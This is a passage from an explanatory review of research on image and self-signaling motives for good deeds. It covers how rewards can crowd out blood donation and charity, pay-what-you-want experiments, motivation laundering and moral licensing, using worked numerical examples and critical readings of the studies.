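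For heroic acts, by contrast, the image gain shrinks as more people act. If 10 people score 10, 80 score 2 and 10 score 0, the gain is 8.2 points when only the top 10 act and 2.9 when the top 90 do. A reward that persuades more people to donate a kidney therefore reduces the image gain from donating, which offsets part of the reward's effect.

Excuses also reduce stigma, because onlookers who know that some people had no chance to help think less badly of anyone who didn't. Compulsion reduces honour, since people who helped are less impressive if onlookers know that some had to. The later self can reason the same way, so someone who may have been ill at the time can look back on staying at home with little shame.

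### Sacrifice that helps nobody

The strength of a good deed as a signal of caring can depend more on how much the giver sacrifices than on how much good it does. A $200 bank transfer may help a charity more than a marathon that raises $100, but the marathon may improve the giver's image more.

Competition between charities can make this wasteful. Suppose a charity has 50 committed and 50 lukewarm supporters, who each give an hour of their time. For a supporter, being sure of being committed rather than lukewarm is worth 4 points. Since everyone gives the same amount, each supporter seems 50% likely to be committed, which is worth 2 points.

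A rival charity now asks for the same hour plus a gruelling run, which takes 1 point from committed people and 5 from lukewarm people. The committed supporters switch, because proving their commitment earns them 4 points, leaving 3 after the run, compared with the 2 they had before. The lukewarm supporters stay, and their image falls from 2 points to 0. The total for all supporters drops from 200 points to 150, and the two charities together receive as much help as before.

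Bénabou and Tirole show that a single charity that wanted everyone's help wouldn't demand the run, because it would have to compensate less committed supporters for looking worse, a loss that a rival charity can ignore. They apply the argument to religious sects that compete in strictness and to charity marathons. They also cite a 2005 newspaper report that many large American health charities got more than a third of their income from endurance events. The effort wasn't necessarily wasted, since a run may attract sponsors who would otherwise have given nothing.

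Economists usually recommend paying people the full value of the good they do for others, but Bénabou and Tirole would subtract what people already gain in image. If an hour of help is worth $30 to others, and someone undecided about volunteering would gain $10 worth of image, the ideal payment is $20. The image gain comes at other people's expense. The undecided person cares less than the existing volunteers but more than the people who stay at home, so volunteering lowers the average level of caring in both groups.

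The same arithmetic applies to self-image if people read their own acts correctly, because gains and losses then cancel out. But the arithmetic assumes that each extra point of confidence is worth the same. If a small rise in confidence keeps someone from giving up useful work, it may be worth more than the confidence other people lose.

### Rival explanations of crowding out

The psychologist Edward Deci's explanation does not require rewards to change what an act shows about a person. According to his and Richard Ryan's *cognitive evaluation theory*, people need to feel competent and to feel that they act by their own choice. A reward that feels controlling weakens their interest in a task, while one that makes them feel competent can strengthen it.

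*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. A common measure of interest was whether people went back to a task in their free time. Rewards for working on a task reduced interest on this measure by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33.

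This undermining effect is fairly well supported, even though Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron argued in 1996 that it was largely a myth. They found no effect on free-time behaviour when they combined all kinds of reward, but they also found that expected tangible rewards reduced free-time interest by 0.25 standard deviations. The support for the effect comes from a different kind of behaviour than the one Bénabou and Tirole modelled in 2006. The early experiments used activities such as puzzles and drawing and measured interest after the reward had ended, whereas the model is about how much people help while the reward is still on offer.

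How someone gives a reward also seems to matter. In one experiment that Deci and colleagues describe, telling people they had done well and "should keep up the good work" left them less interested than telling them only that they had done well. This fits a loss of autonomy better than overjustification, because the praise was for the same performance in both cases. Young children are another problem for overjustification, because they lose interest after rewards even though they don't yet reason that a reward makes enjoyment a less likely explanation for doing something. Lepper and colleagues later suggested that children first learn from experience that anything a parent makes them do before they can play is probably unpleasant.

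A similar explanation is that a reward is bad news about the task. In the model in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003), a parent or employer knows more than the child or worker about how unpleasant or difficult a task is. If parents pay children only to read dull books, a child who is offered $5 should expect a dull one. The $5 still makes the child more likely to read it, but once the payments stop, the child will be less willing to read similar books. Tom Sawyer used the same reasoning in reverse when he made the other boys pay to whitewash his fence. A reward is bad news only if whoever offers it knows something the other person doesn't, and is more inclined to pay when the task is unattractive or the person isn't good at it.

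The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Spoiled evidence of caring | Loss of autonomy | Bad news about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward changes | What the act shows about the person | Whether the person feels in control | What the person expects the task to be like |
| When people should do less | While the reward is on offer | After it ends | After it ends |
| What should prevent the fall | A reward that everyone values equally | A reward that doesn't feel controlling | A reward set by someone who knows nothing special about the task |

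A researcher could separate two of them by openly tossing a coin to decide whether to pay volunteers. The volunteers would then learn nothing about the task from the payment, but it would still give them a reason to help other than caring.

People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) argue in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* that getting vaccinated was therefore never clear evidence of caring about others, so paying people to do it can't weaken that evidence much. They predicted no crowding out, and their experiment supported the prediction.

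*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from 513 adults who were hesitant about vaccination. Asking them to consider a payment for a COVID-19 vaccine reduced their perception of its safety by 9 percentage points, as one would expect if they took the payment as a bad sign about the vaccine. It also reduced prosocial attitudes towards vaccination by 10 points, which is harder to reconcile with Kornhauser and colleagues' argument. One in seven were willing to have the vaccine without an incentive but declined when asked to consider the payment. That figure doesn't count anyone who changed their mind in the other direction.

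Real payments can still increase vaccination. *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment in which a guaranteed $20 raised uptake of COVID-19 boosters by 9 percentage points in the long run. The payment may have weakened some people's other reasons for getting vaccinated, just as a reward of 1 in the worked example increases total hours but reduces the hours people volunteer for their image.

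## Experiments on rewards, discounts and chosen prices

Blood donation is the usual test case for the claim that paying people for a good deed can make them less likely to do it. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared Britain, which took blood only from unpaid donors, with the United States, which depended mostly on paid ones. He argued that unpaid donation was safer, cheaper and morally better. Niza, Tung and Marteau point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (2013) that he did not predict that payment would reduce the amount of blood people gave. Many people have read him as predicting this, though, and researchers went on to test it.

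### A fee for new blood donors

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, recruited 262 students in Gothenburg who had not given blood in the previous five years. After a talk by a nurse, the students went at random to one of three rooms, where a questionnaire offered them the health examination that new Swedish donors must pass. Students in the first room would get nothing for it. Those in the second would get 50 kronor, about $7, and those in the third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The shares who agreed to the examination were:

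| | No fee | Fee | Fee, with charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | About a third | About a third | About a third |

Self-signaling predicts both the fall and the recovery. A student who agrees without a fee has good evidence that they care about patients. A student who agrees for a fee may have done it for the money, and can remove that doubt by giving the money away. Of the 39 students who agreed in the third room, 29 gave their fee away. A wish to help sick children explains the recovery less well, because students in the second room could also have given their fee to charity later. If the fee made the examination seem unpleasant, it should have done so in the third room too.

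But the third room also gave students more choice, so the offer may have felt less controlling. The students could also see one another's choices, because those who said no left the room, while those who said yes stayed to fill in a form and then took a bus to the hospital together. Mellström and Johannesson attributed the results to a wish for other people's esteem.

The statistical evidence is also weak. With just under 90 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points in either direction about one time in six. The fall among women was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but narrowly missed significance once the researchers controlled for the women's field of study. The researchers had not planned to compare the sexes, and the evidence that women and men responded differently was only suggestive. An ethics committee also required them to tell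 recruits that the study was about blood donation, which probably attracted people who were already interested.

### Rewards at real blood drives

Later studies covered far more people. Niza and colleagues reviewed seven randomized trials with 93,328 participants and pooled five of them. If 10 people in 100 would give blood without a reward, their best estimate is that about 12 would give with one, but the data are compatible with anything from 9 to 15. They concluded that rewards had no effect, which is too strong, since the data also fit a 50% rise. The data do not fit a large fall like the one among the women in Gothenburg, which on the same scale would take 10 donors down to about 4. Niza and colleagues note that larger studies did not reproduce the difference between women and men.

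A newer review reached a similarly uncertain result. Irving, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review and network meta‐analysis of incentive‐ and non‐incentive‐based interventions*, combined 27 trials and found no evidence that money increased blood donation. Other rewards worked only among people who had given blood before. A letter followed by a telephone call roughly tripled the odds of donating, a much larger effect than that of either kind of reward.

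Irving and colleagues treated all sums of money as equivalent, which could easily hide an effect. In a field experiment in Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the more valuable rewards brought in more donors, and that the increase grew with the value (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*). But WRVO (2013) reported that a Swiss lottery ticket worth only a little over $5 raised the donation rate by about 5 percentage points.

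In *Rewarding Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report a field experiment with nearly 100,000 Americans in which rewards also increased blood donation. Some of the extra donors at a drive would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring one, but others brought more people along, and the total still rose.

People in this experiment who received a surprise reward were less likely to give blood afterwards than people who received nothing. Lacetera and colleagues suggest that the surprise damaged some donors' intrinsic motivation. Self-signaling doesn't easily explain this, because an unexpected reward can't have been the reason for the donation. Donors who remember that the reward was a surprise should see the donation as just as good a sign of caring as before. Donors might remember the reward and forget that it was a surprise, but it seems more likely that some came to expect a reward and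 were disappointed when the next drive didn't offer one.

The closest later match to Gothenburg's charity option comes from Granada. In *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025) studied 344 blood drives and 21,888 people. At some drives, each attempt to give blood triggered a contribution for children in developing countries, and these pledges raised donation by about 5%. Donors couldn't keep the money, so they had no reason to suspect themselves of wanting it. But each donation also did more good, so people who cared only about the results had a stronger reason to give.

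Some Chinese provinces reward frequent donors with privileges such as free bus travel and free hospital consultations. BMJ Group reported in January 2026 that donations in three provinces with this system were 3.5% higher by the end of its second year and 7.7% higher by the end of its fifth. The study was observational, and its data ended in 2018, when only one of the provinces had reached a fifth year. A privilege reserved for frequent donors is partly a badge of honour, so it may strengthen the signal as well as weaken it.

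The World Health Organization still wants all blood to come from unpaid volunteers, but half of the countries surveyed in *Blood donor incentives across 63 countries* (2024) use some kind of high-value reward.

### Payment in front of an audience

Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier compared paid and unpaid good deeds with and without onlookers. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes, and gave money to a charity for each pair of presses. Some students also earned the same amount for themselves. Students in the public condition knew that they would have to tell the other participants which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and how much they had earned. When students thought that others at Princeton approved of the charity, they pressed this many pairs on average:

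| | No pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

An audience raised unpaid effort by half. Pay raised effort by about a third in private but not in public, where the average fell from 822 to 702 pairs of key presses, a difference that could easily be chance. Fatigue doesn't explain why pay failed to raise effort in public, because another 26 students, whom the researchers paid well to press as often as they could, averaged 1,290 pairs. An audience made no significant difference to unpaid effort for charities the students thought unpopular, so they weren't just showing off their speed.

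The researchers found a similar pattern when people at a university gym rode exercise bikes for charity. Pay added about half a mile to the distance people rode in private and nothing to the distance they rode in public. However, the researchers introduced pay only in the last weeks of the campaign, so people who disliked the idea could have stayed away.

These results are good evidence that pay harms reputation, but they give less support to the idea that it harms self-image. The students working in private also knew they were earning money. If that had made their effort much less reassuring to them, they should have worked less, but a payment of $3.50 for the first 600 pairs made them work harder. The formula for average hours is consistent with this, because a reward does less damage to self-image when people remember how much they wanted the money.

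Public recognition doesn't always help either. Lorenz Goette and Egon Tripodi ran large experiments with members of Italy's main blood donors' association, offering some of them recognition on social media or among a group of peers. A simple request to donate worked at least as well. Members may have worried about seeming to donate for the recognition. Because they already belonged to the association, they may also have felt little need to prove their generosity.

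### Cinema tickets with a discount and a donation

Dubé, Luo and Fang (2017), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, worked with a Chinese mobile phone company to study self-image in cinema ticket purchases made by phone, where the buyer has no obvious audience. Each subscriber received one of 21 offers by text message, chosen at random. The offers combined different discounts on a ticket with different donations to charity. The 2015 trial record lists 30,300 subscribers, while the publisher's press release, *New study finds price discounts may backfire when combined with large donations* (2017), gives more than 40,000.

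Discounts and donations each increased ticket sales when offered alone. When the donation was 10–15% of the full price, people readily bought tickets with a small discount, but larger discounts reduced sales.

An example shows how self-signaling could produce this pattern. Suppose 50 of 100 subscribers care about the charity, of whom 40 are comfortably off and 10 have to watch their spending. Of the 50 who don't care, 30 are comfortably off and 20 watch their spending. Being sure that one cares is worth 1.3 points. Apart from self-image, a full-price ticket leaves comfortable people 1 point worse off if they care and 2 if they don't. People who watch their spending lose 3 points if they care and 4 if they don't. A small discount is worth 2 points to them and a large one 5, but either is worth almost nothing to comfortable people.

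| Discount | Who buys | Number of buyers | Share of buyers who care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comfortable people who care | 40 | 100% |
| Small | Everyone who cares | 50 | 100% |
| Large | Everyone who watches their spending | 30 | 33% |

The small discount brings in 10 more people who care, and the large one also brings in 20 who don't. If everyone who cares still bought a ticket, a buyer would be only 71% likely to care. That likelihood is worth 0.93 points, less than the 1 point comfortable people lose by buying, so all 40 of them stop buying.

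Dubé and colleagues also asked people how good they felt about themselves. The ratings were lower for tickets that combined a large donation with a large discount, as self-signaling predicts. But according to the press release, this was a survey of buyers, and a large discount may attract people who would not have felt proud of a charitable purchase at any price.

Chicago Booth's *Why Donors Prefer a Way Out to a Fuzzy Feeling* describes three other explanations that the researchers rejected:

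- **Reputation.** People made their choices in private, on their phones.
- **A general loss of inner motivation.** Small discounts did not have the same effect as large ones.
- **Doubts about the tickets.** Heavily discounted tickets sold well when there was no donation.

The third reply does not rule out distrust of the donation. A subscriber who trusts a half-price ticket might still wonder how the seller can afford to donate as well, and suspect that the charity will never get the money. That doubt would arise only when a large discount was combined with a donation, which is when sales fell.

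The researchers then fitted a model of demand in which people care about the ticket, the donation and what they will believe about themselves after choosing. Versions without self-signaling fitted the data less well. In the best-fitting version, people responded to the donations mainly because of self-image and only slightly because of altruism. This is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much self-signaling matters in a real market. However, comparing models can rule out only the explanations that the researchers included in them.

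From a pilot, the researchers expected about 2% of people to buy at 30% off and 5% at 50% off, so one of the smallest groups, with about 700 subscribers, would contain only 14 to 35 buyers. They also registered the trial more than a year after they finished collecting the data, so the registration doesn't show which comparisons they had planned. The fall in demand is striking, and it would be worth repeating the trial with more people per offer.

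### When people name their own price

Some sellers let customers pay whatever they want, including nothing. A customer who cares only about money should always take the product and pay nothing. In *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012) suggest that some people would rather go without the product than learn that they are cheap.

The first test took place at an amusement park that sold photos of people on a ride. On some days, riders could pay what they wanted for a photo. On others, they could do the same, but half the money went to a charity for seriously ill people.

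| | Riders | Bought a photo | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay what you want | 28,263 | 8.39% | $0.92 |
| Pay what you want, half to charity | 25,968 | 4.49% | $5.33 |

Adding the charity nearly halved the number of buyers. A rider who wanted a photo for $1 could still have bought one and given 50 cents to the charity, whereas refusing gave it nothing. The drop is hard to explain by concern for patients, but it makes sense if paying $1 had come to look stingy.

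The buyers who remained also paid more than they would have without the charity. Even if every rider who dropped out would have paid nothing, their absence would have raised the average price only to about $1.72. Total payments rose from about 8 cents per rider to 24 cents, so the park earned more even after giving half to charity.

The riders were not alone, though, because a cashier took their money. Gneezy and colleagues also tested a screen that showed each payment to the people waiting behind. Payments did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that self-signaling explained the result. But a rider embarrassed to hand a cashier $1 may not care much whether the next person in the queue can see it too.

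The second experiment took place on sightseeing boats, which normally sold passengers' photos for $15. The researchers randomly assigned 20 cruises to each of three pricing schemes. When the photo cost $15, 23% of people bought it, and when it cost $5, 64% did. When passengers could name their own price, only 55% bought it, even though they could have chosen to pay $5. Those who bought it paid $6.43 on average.

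With a fixed price of $5, passengers don't have to decide what would be fair, and on Gneezy and colleagues' account, paying $5 shows nothing bad about them. But choosing a price also takes some thought, and a person in a hurry to leave the boat may not bother. People also like an obvious bargain, such as a photo marked down from $15 to $5.

In the third experiment, 257 customers at a Vienna restaurant paid what they wanted for a buffet. Some paid a member of staff at the counter, and others put their money in an envelope and dropped it in a box. When customers were not told what others had paid, those at the counter paid €4.66 on average and those with envelopes paid €0.71 more. When the researchers told customers that others had recently paid an average of €6, paying privately made no significant difference to the amount.

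Concern for their reputation should have made people pay more at the counter. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that customers who pay while someone watches can't tell whether they are being fair or just avoiding embarrassment, so a fair payment does less for their self-image. Being watched would then undermine the payment as evidence of their fairness, in the same way as a fee.

However, each envelope also contained €20 in change so that customers could pay exactly what they wanted without asking for help. Customers may have paid more because the restaurant had trusted them with this money. The effect also shrank when the researchers controlled for customers' ages, and they present the result only as proof that an audience can sometimes reduce payments.

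The amusement park experiment is the hardest of the three to explain without some concern for image, because the charity made people less willing to take something they could have had for free. It is less clear whether they were protecting their image in their own eyes or in the cashier's.

### Giving back an earned reward

Someone who was paid for a good deed can still try to make it reflect better on them by returning the money. Kirgios, Chang and colleagues (2020) call this *motivation laundering* in *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*. They paid 763 people online $2 each to write an encouraging letter to a child in hospital, then invited everyone to give up some or all of the money. They encouraged one group to treat "the joy and hope you've spread" as their reward, and another to treat the letter-writing practice as theirs. A third group received only the invitation.

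| Suggested reward | Gave up some money | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and hope | 40.6% | 47.4 cents |
| Letter-writing practice | 29.0% | 35.6 cents |
| None | 27.1% | 31.2 cents |

The message about letter-writing practice is a useful comparison because it also pressed people to give up money, but didn't remind them of a motive they would be proud of. People who had spent longer on their letters responded more strongly to the message about joy and hope. Kirgios and colleagues think these people had more to gain by showing that their motives were pure. A simpler possibility is that they cared more about the children from the start and found the message more moving. The researchers could also see who kept the money, so some people may have given it up to impress them.

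People who had read about joy and hope were about as willing as the others to take part in a similar study for $1, which is evidence against guilt as an explanation. If the message had made them feel guilty about being paid, fewer of them should have wanted to come back.

The second study involved 17,968 members of an American gym chain who had earned about $2 each in a four-week exercise programme. An email invited them to claim the money or donate it back to the programme. When the email encouraged them to treat their new healthy habits as their reward, 8.9% claimed the money, compared with 9.7% otherwise. The researchers counted everyone else as a donor, including people who didn't reply, so the reported donation rates of 91.1% and 90.3% make people look much more generous than they were.

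The effect of the message fell by about half with each extra week between the end of the programme and the day people received it. One might expect the opposite on Bénabou and Tirole's account, since people who no longer remember why they exercised should have more to learn from turning down the money. But they may also have stopped thinking about the programme, or cared less about what it showed.

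These studies suggest that rewards could be used without losing their benefits by paying people first and then letting them give the money back. This might not work for long, because if people knew in advance that they could return the payment, keeping it would become a sign of greed, and some might avoid the deed, like the riders who passed up a photo.

### How often rewards backfire

The best evidence comes from blood donation, which rewards rarely reduce. IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences* describes a 2013 review by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim of 19 rewards tested in field studies with actual donors. Eighteen increased donation, and the other, a free cholesterol test, had no effect. The count doesn't show how large the increases were, and the pooled trials leave their average size uncertain. But if rewards often caused a large fall in donation,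 at least a few of the 19 should have shown one.

A reward is most likely to reduce good deeds when people do them largely for what the deeds show about them, and when the reward attracts many people who don't care about the cause. It must also attract fewer people than it puts off. The cinema tickets may meet all three conditions, since a buyer could easily do without the film and a large discount appeals to people with no interest in the charity. Blood donors usually have other reasons to give, and a lottery ticket is unlikely to make many of them doubt those reasons.

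Partial crowding out is probably much more common than a fall in the total. At Princeton, pay added 192 pairs of key presses in private but made no significant difference in public, so it must have weakened some other motive when people were watching. A charity that looked only at the public total might have concluded that its volunteers didn't care about money.

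## What one good deed does to the next

Giving to charity once may make someone more or less likely to give again. In *moral consistency*, a good deed leads someone to behave better afterwards, while in *moral licensing* it leads them to behave less well. In *moral cleansing*, a bad deed leads someone to behave better, as when a person snaps at a colleague and then puts extra money in a collection box on the way home.

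Good deeds can be correlated even when one doesn't affect the next. Generous people give often, so a first gift predicts a second even if it does nothing to cause it. Chance can produce the opposite pattern. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* describes an experiment in which people played 16 dictator games in one session and gave less after a generous choice and more after a selfish one. This looks like licensing and cleansing, but someone who picked each gift at random would show the same pattern, because an unusually large gift is likely to be followed by a smaller one. To avoid both problems, researchers have to vary the first deed themselves.

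### Three patterns from one motive

The wish to see oneself as kind could produce any of the three patterns. It gives people a reason to do the next good deed only if they would think better of themselves for doing it than for refusing, and their last choice affects how much better.

On the empty street in the earlier example, half of kind people and a tenth of the others give a beggar a coin. Compare this with an office collection for a sick colleague, to which all kind people and 60% of the others give. Suppose that people start out 60% sure of being kind, and that the shares who give stay the same each time. The table shows how many percentage points surer they would be after giving next time than after refusing:

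| Last choice | Beggar | Office collection |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 43 | 71 |
| Gave | 17 | 81 |
| Refused | 49 | 0 |

Someone who has given to one beggar is 88% sure of being kind, and would still be 81% sure after walking past the next. They have less reason to give again, which favours licensing. Someone who walked past the first beggar has slightly more reason to give to the second, which favours cleansing. At the office, a first gift favours consistency, because the giver now has a better opinion of themselves to lose and a later refusal would still prove them unkind, while someone who has already refused has no good opinion of themselves left to protect.

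Consistency can have other causes. People who conclude from their own donation that they care about refugees may give again simply because they think they care. Helping can become a habit. In Bénabou and Tirole's account of escalating commitment, good deeds can also make a good self-image more valuable.

A theory that allows every pattern is useful only if researchers can use it to predict which one will occur. They have focused on how much the person gave up to do the first deed, whether they chose to do it, and who was watching.

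### Gifts that cost something

Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that a good deed leads to more good behaviour if it was costly, because people take a costly deed as a sign that they are prosocial and then act accordingly. A costless deed is a weak sign, so they argued that it is less likely to lead to more good behaviour and may even lead to licensing.

A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported the idea that a good deed's effect on later behaviour depends on whether the deed was costly. The laboratory experiment randomly assigned people to make a donation that cost them either something or nothing. Those who made the costly donation were more likely to behave honestly afterwards. *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior* (Hofmeier and Strang, 2023) summarises the overall result as showing that people behaved more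 prosocially only after a costly deed, while costless deeds had no effect or made them less prosocial.

Cost should matter to a self-signaller, as it does to an onlooker, because it deters people who don't care. But it can deter them only if they can refuse, and Heger and Slonim (2019), in *Altruism begets altruism*, point out that everyone in Gneezy and colleagues' laboratory experiment had to donate. People required to give $5 are no more likely to be kind than people whose required donation costs them nothing, so neither group would learn anything about themselves if they read their own acts correctly.

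Perhaps the participants took the donation at face value and overlooked that they had no choice. The large replication of dissonance experiments makes this more plausible, since having more choice made no significant difference to how far people's attitudes shifted. Heger and Slonim suggest that the costly donation may instead have made good behaviour more salient. The laboratory result is therefore better evidence that cost affects later behaviour than that self-signaling explains the effect.

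### Giving after a nudge

Heger and Slonim used a *default*, the option people get if they do nothing, to change how many people gave while leaving them free to choose. *Nudge for Good?* notes that people who give more under a default may feel licensed to give less later, so charities might worry about using defaults this way.

The main experiment involved 415 American online workers. Some began with $1 in cash and others with a $1.50 donation to the charity CARE. People in a pilot had, on average, found the two options equally attractive. Participants listed three ways to spend the money, or three ways CARE might spend it, and answered some unrelated questions. The researchers then let them swap. People who began with the donation were twice as likely to end up donating. Everyone then chose how to divide a second sum between themselves and a different charity, Save the Children.

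The default changed only some people's first choice, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect of giving. Suppose 30 in 100 people give when the default is cash and 60 in 100 give when it is a donation, and that the second time, 12 more in 100 give in the donation group than in the cash group. If the default affects the second choice only through the first, these 12 must come from the 30 whose first choice it changed. The first gift therefore raised those people's chance of giving the second time by 12/30, or 40 percentage points.

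The 2019 draft of *Giving begets giving* (2022) estimated that a first gift raised the chance of a second by 40 percentage points, tripling it. In the published version, the estimated relative increase ranges from 66% to 200%. The draft also reports an increase of 83 percentage points among people who had given to charity fewer than four times in the past year. Taken literally, this would raise their chance of giving again from about 17% to 100%, so the estimate is probably very imprecise.

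The method works only if the default doesn't directly affect the second choice. To check this, Heger and Slonim gave other people either the cash or the donation without letting them swap. These two groups were equally generous the second time, even when asked to consider whether they would want to swap. Choosing to give therefore seems to be what led to more giving.

Self-signaling fits this result, because only a free choice is evidence about the person who makes it. But someone who stuck with a default donation might have done so out of laziness, and would have to overlook this to find the gift very reassuring about their own values. Participants may also have wanted to seem consistent to the researchers, since the second choice came soon after the first. Heger and Slonim's own model treats giving as a habit, which does not require a wish to think well of oneself.

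Forced donations had no effect in Heger and Slonim's study, but costly ones did in Gneezy and colleagues' laboratory. One difference is that Heger and Slonim's forced donors never had any cash to give up. An experiment that varied both cost and choice could test whether a deed must be both costly and voluntary to make people more generous later.

### Observed giving and altruistic capital

Aristotle thought that people become virtuous by practising virtuous acts. The economists Nava Ashraf and Oriana Bandiera similarly propose that people build up *altruistic capital* by behaving altruistically, and that this capital makes them more altruistic later. On this view, if an audience makes people more generous, they should remain more generous after it has gone.

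Hofmeier and Strang tested this with two experiments in Bonn. In the first, 203 people counted zeros in tables to raise up to €2.90 for a children's charity. Some worked in private, while others knew that another participant was watching their results on a screen and that they would have to report their total in person. Afterwards, everyone opened an envelope containing their €5 payment and could secretly donate any part of it. In the second, 77 people raised money by pressing keys for five minutes, and some had to announce their total to the whole room. Everyone then repeated the task anonymously.

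The audience increased effort only weakly in the first experiment and not at all in the second. It had no significant effect on later private giving in either experiment. This is not strong evidence against altruistic capital, because an audience that hardly changes the first deed can't add much to that capital.

Even if the audience had worked, self-signaling gives a reason to expect little effect on later giving. People who raise money in front of others may suspect that they did it to impress the audience, which makes the deed weaker evidence of their own kindness. According to *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, people even strive less to be moral after others have recognised their good deeds, perhaps because the recognition already gave them the confirmation they wanted.

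### The first licensing studies

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported the best-known early studies of licensing in 2001. Engel and Szech's *A little good is good enough* (2020) describes one in which participants first made an imaginary hiring decision. The best applicant was African American for some participants and white for others. They then imagined a police chief hiring a deputy in a racially tense town, and rated whether the job suited a white or a black person better. Those who had been able to show they weren't prejudiced, by choosing the African American applicant, were more likely to prefer a white deputy. A second study found a similar pattern for sexism.

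*Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* sets out two common explanations of how a good deed can license a bad one. Under *moral credits*, good deeds are like bank deposits that people can later spend. Someone who volunteered this morning may think that keeping extra change from a shop is wrong but that they have earned it. Under *moral credentials*, the good deed changes what the later act seems to mean. Someone who has just chosen a black applicant can tell themselves that they prefer a white officer for practical reasons.

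Credentials are closer to self-signaling, because they work by making the second act weaker evidence of a bad character. They should help most when the second act is ambiguous. But choosing the best applicant required no sacrifice, so it was weak evidence of a good character. The participants either took it as stronger evidence than it was or were thinking about how the researchers would judge their answers.

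### What the meta-analyses found

The evidence for licensing is weaker than it looked in 2015, when Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled the existing experiments. They found that people who had done or recalled a good deed behaved less well than others by 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Kuper and Bott used two methods to correct for the tendency of positive results to get published more often. One gave an estimate of 0.18 and the other −0.05, a very slight effect in the direction of consistency. Several replications, some of them large, also failed.

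Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggest that the replications failed because licensing is mainly about reputation. Many researchers had moved their experiments online, where participants have less reason to feel that anyone is watching. Rotella and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether other people could see what participants did. Their estimates, in standard deviations, were:

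| | Comparisons | Participants | Licensing effect | Effect after correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observation | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Other people nearby | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Direct observation | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 means an average person who had done a good deed then behaved less well than about 70% of the comparison group. This would be a substantial effect, but it comes from 11 comparisons with about 50 people each. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If significant results were more likely to be published, small studies like these could report large effects even if licensing were weak or didn't exist. The researchers tried to correct for this, but 11 comparisons are too few for a precise correction, and the corrected estimate could be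 anywhere from 0 to 0.79.

The original researchers didn't randomly assign people to do both tasks with or without an audience, so the studies with an audience may differ in other ways from those without one. Online testing can't explain every failed replication, since Bahník and Vranka found no licensing in a laboratory experiment on taking bribes.

The estimate for unobserved people is firmer because it comes from a much larger sample, and it counts against the idea that people generally license themselves in private. However, results varied a lot between studies, so some good deeds may have led to licensing and others to consistency, and the two may have roughly cancelled out. The beggar and office examples show how that could happen, but nobody has yet used a difference like the one between them to predict which studies of unobserved people would find licensing.

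The credentials explanation was not well supported. Rotella and colleagues rated how clearly each second act reflected on a person's character, and licensing was not significantly stronger when the act was ambiguous.

### Good in public, selfish in private

*Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) models how licensing could work through reputation. In the model, everyone sees a person's public acts, but only some people also see their private ones. A good public act makes the person look better to everyone, so a selfish private act does less damage to their image.

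Suppose people have scores from 0 to 10 for how much they care about others, with all scores equally common. Helping makes a person worse off by 9 minus their score, and looking one point more caring to people whose opinion matters to them is worth 1 point. If everyone can see who helps, people with scores above 4 help. They average 7 and the rest average 2, so the image gain from helping is 5 points, which is what a person with a score of 4 loses by helping.

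Now suppose that half of a person's relationships are public and half are private. People in the private half see both how the person treats them and how the person behaves in public. In equilibrium, people with scores above 1.6 help in public, but only those above 4.8 help in private. Someone who helps in public but refuses in private must score between 1.6 and 4.8, so people in the private half think of them as a 3.2. With no public record, a refusal would have made them look like a 2. The image gain from helping in private falls from 5 points to 4.2.

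People help more in public because public help also impresses the people in their private relationships. Hong and colleagues call this *cheap signaling*. It becomes less cheap as more relationships become public, because people must then help more often to get the same benefit. Fewer people help in public as a result, so doing so becomes a better sign of caring and protects people more when they are selfish in private:

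| Share of relationships that are public | Help in public | Help in private | Help overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 84% | 52% | 68% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% | – | 60% |

Making more behaviour visible can therefore reduce the total amount of help, even though people behave better in public than in private.

Hong and colleagues tested the model with 179 students at Wuhan University. For each of five low-income sanitation workers, a student could give up 20 yuan, about $2.70, to provide a lunch worth 30 yuan. The students made these choices in six situations, which ranged from all five choices being private to all five being public. Five observers then rated each student's generosity from 0 to 5 after seeing whatever was public in one of the situations.

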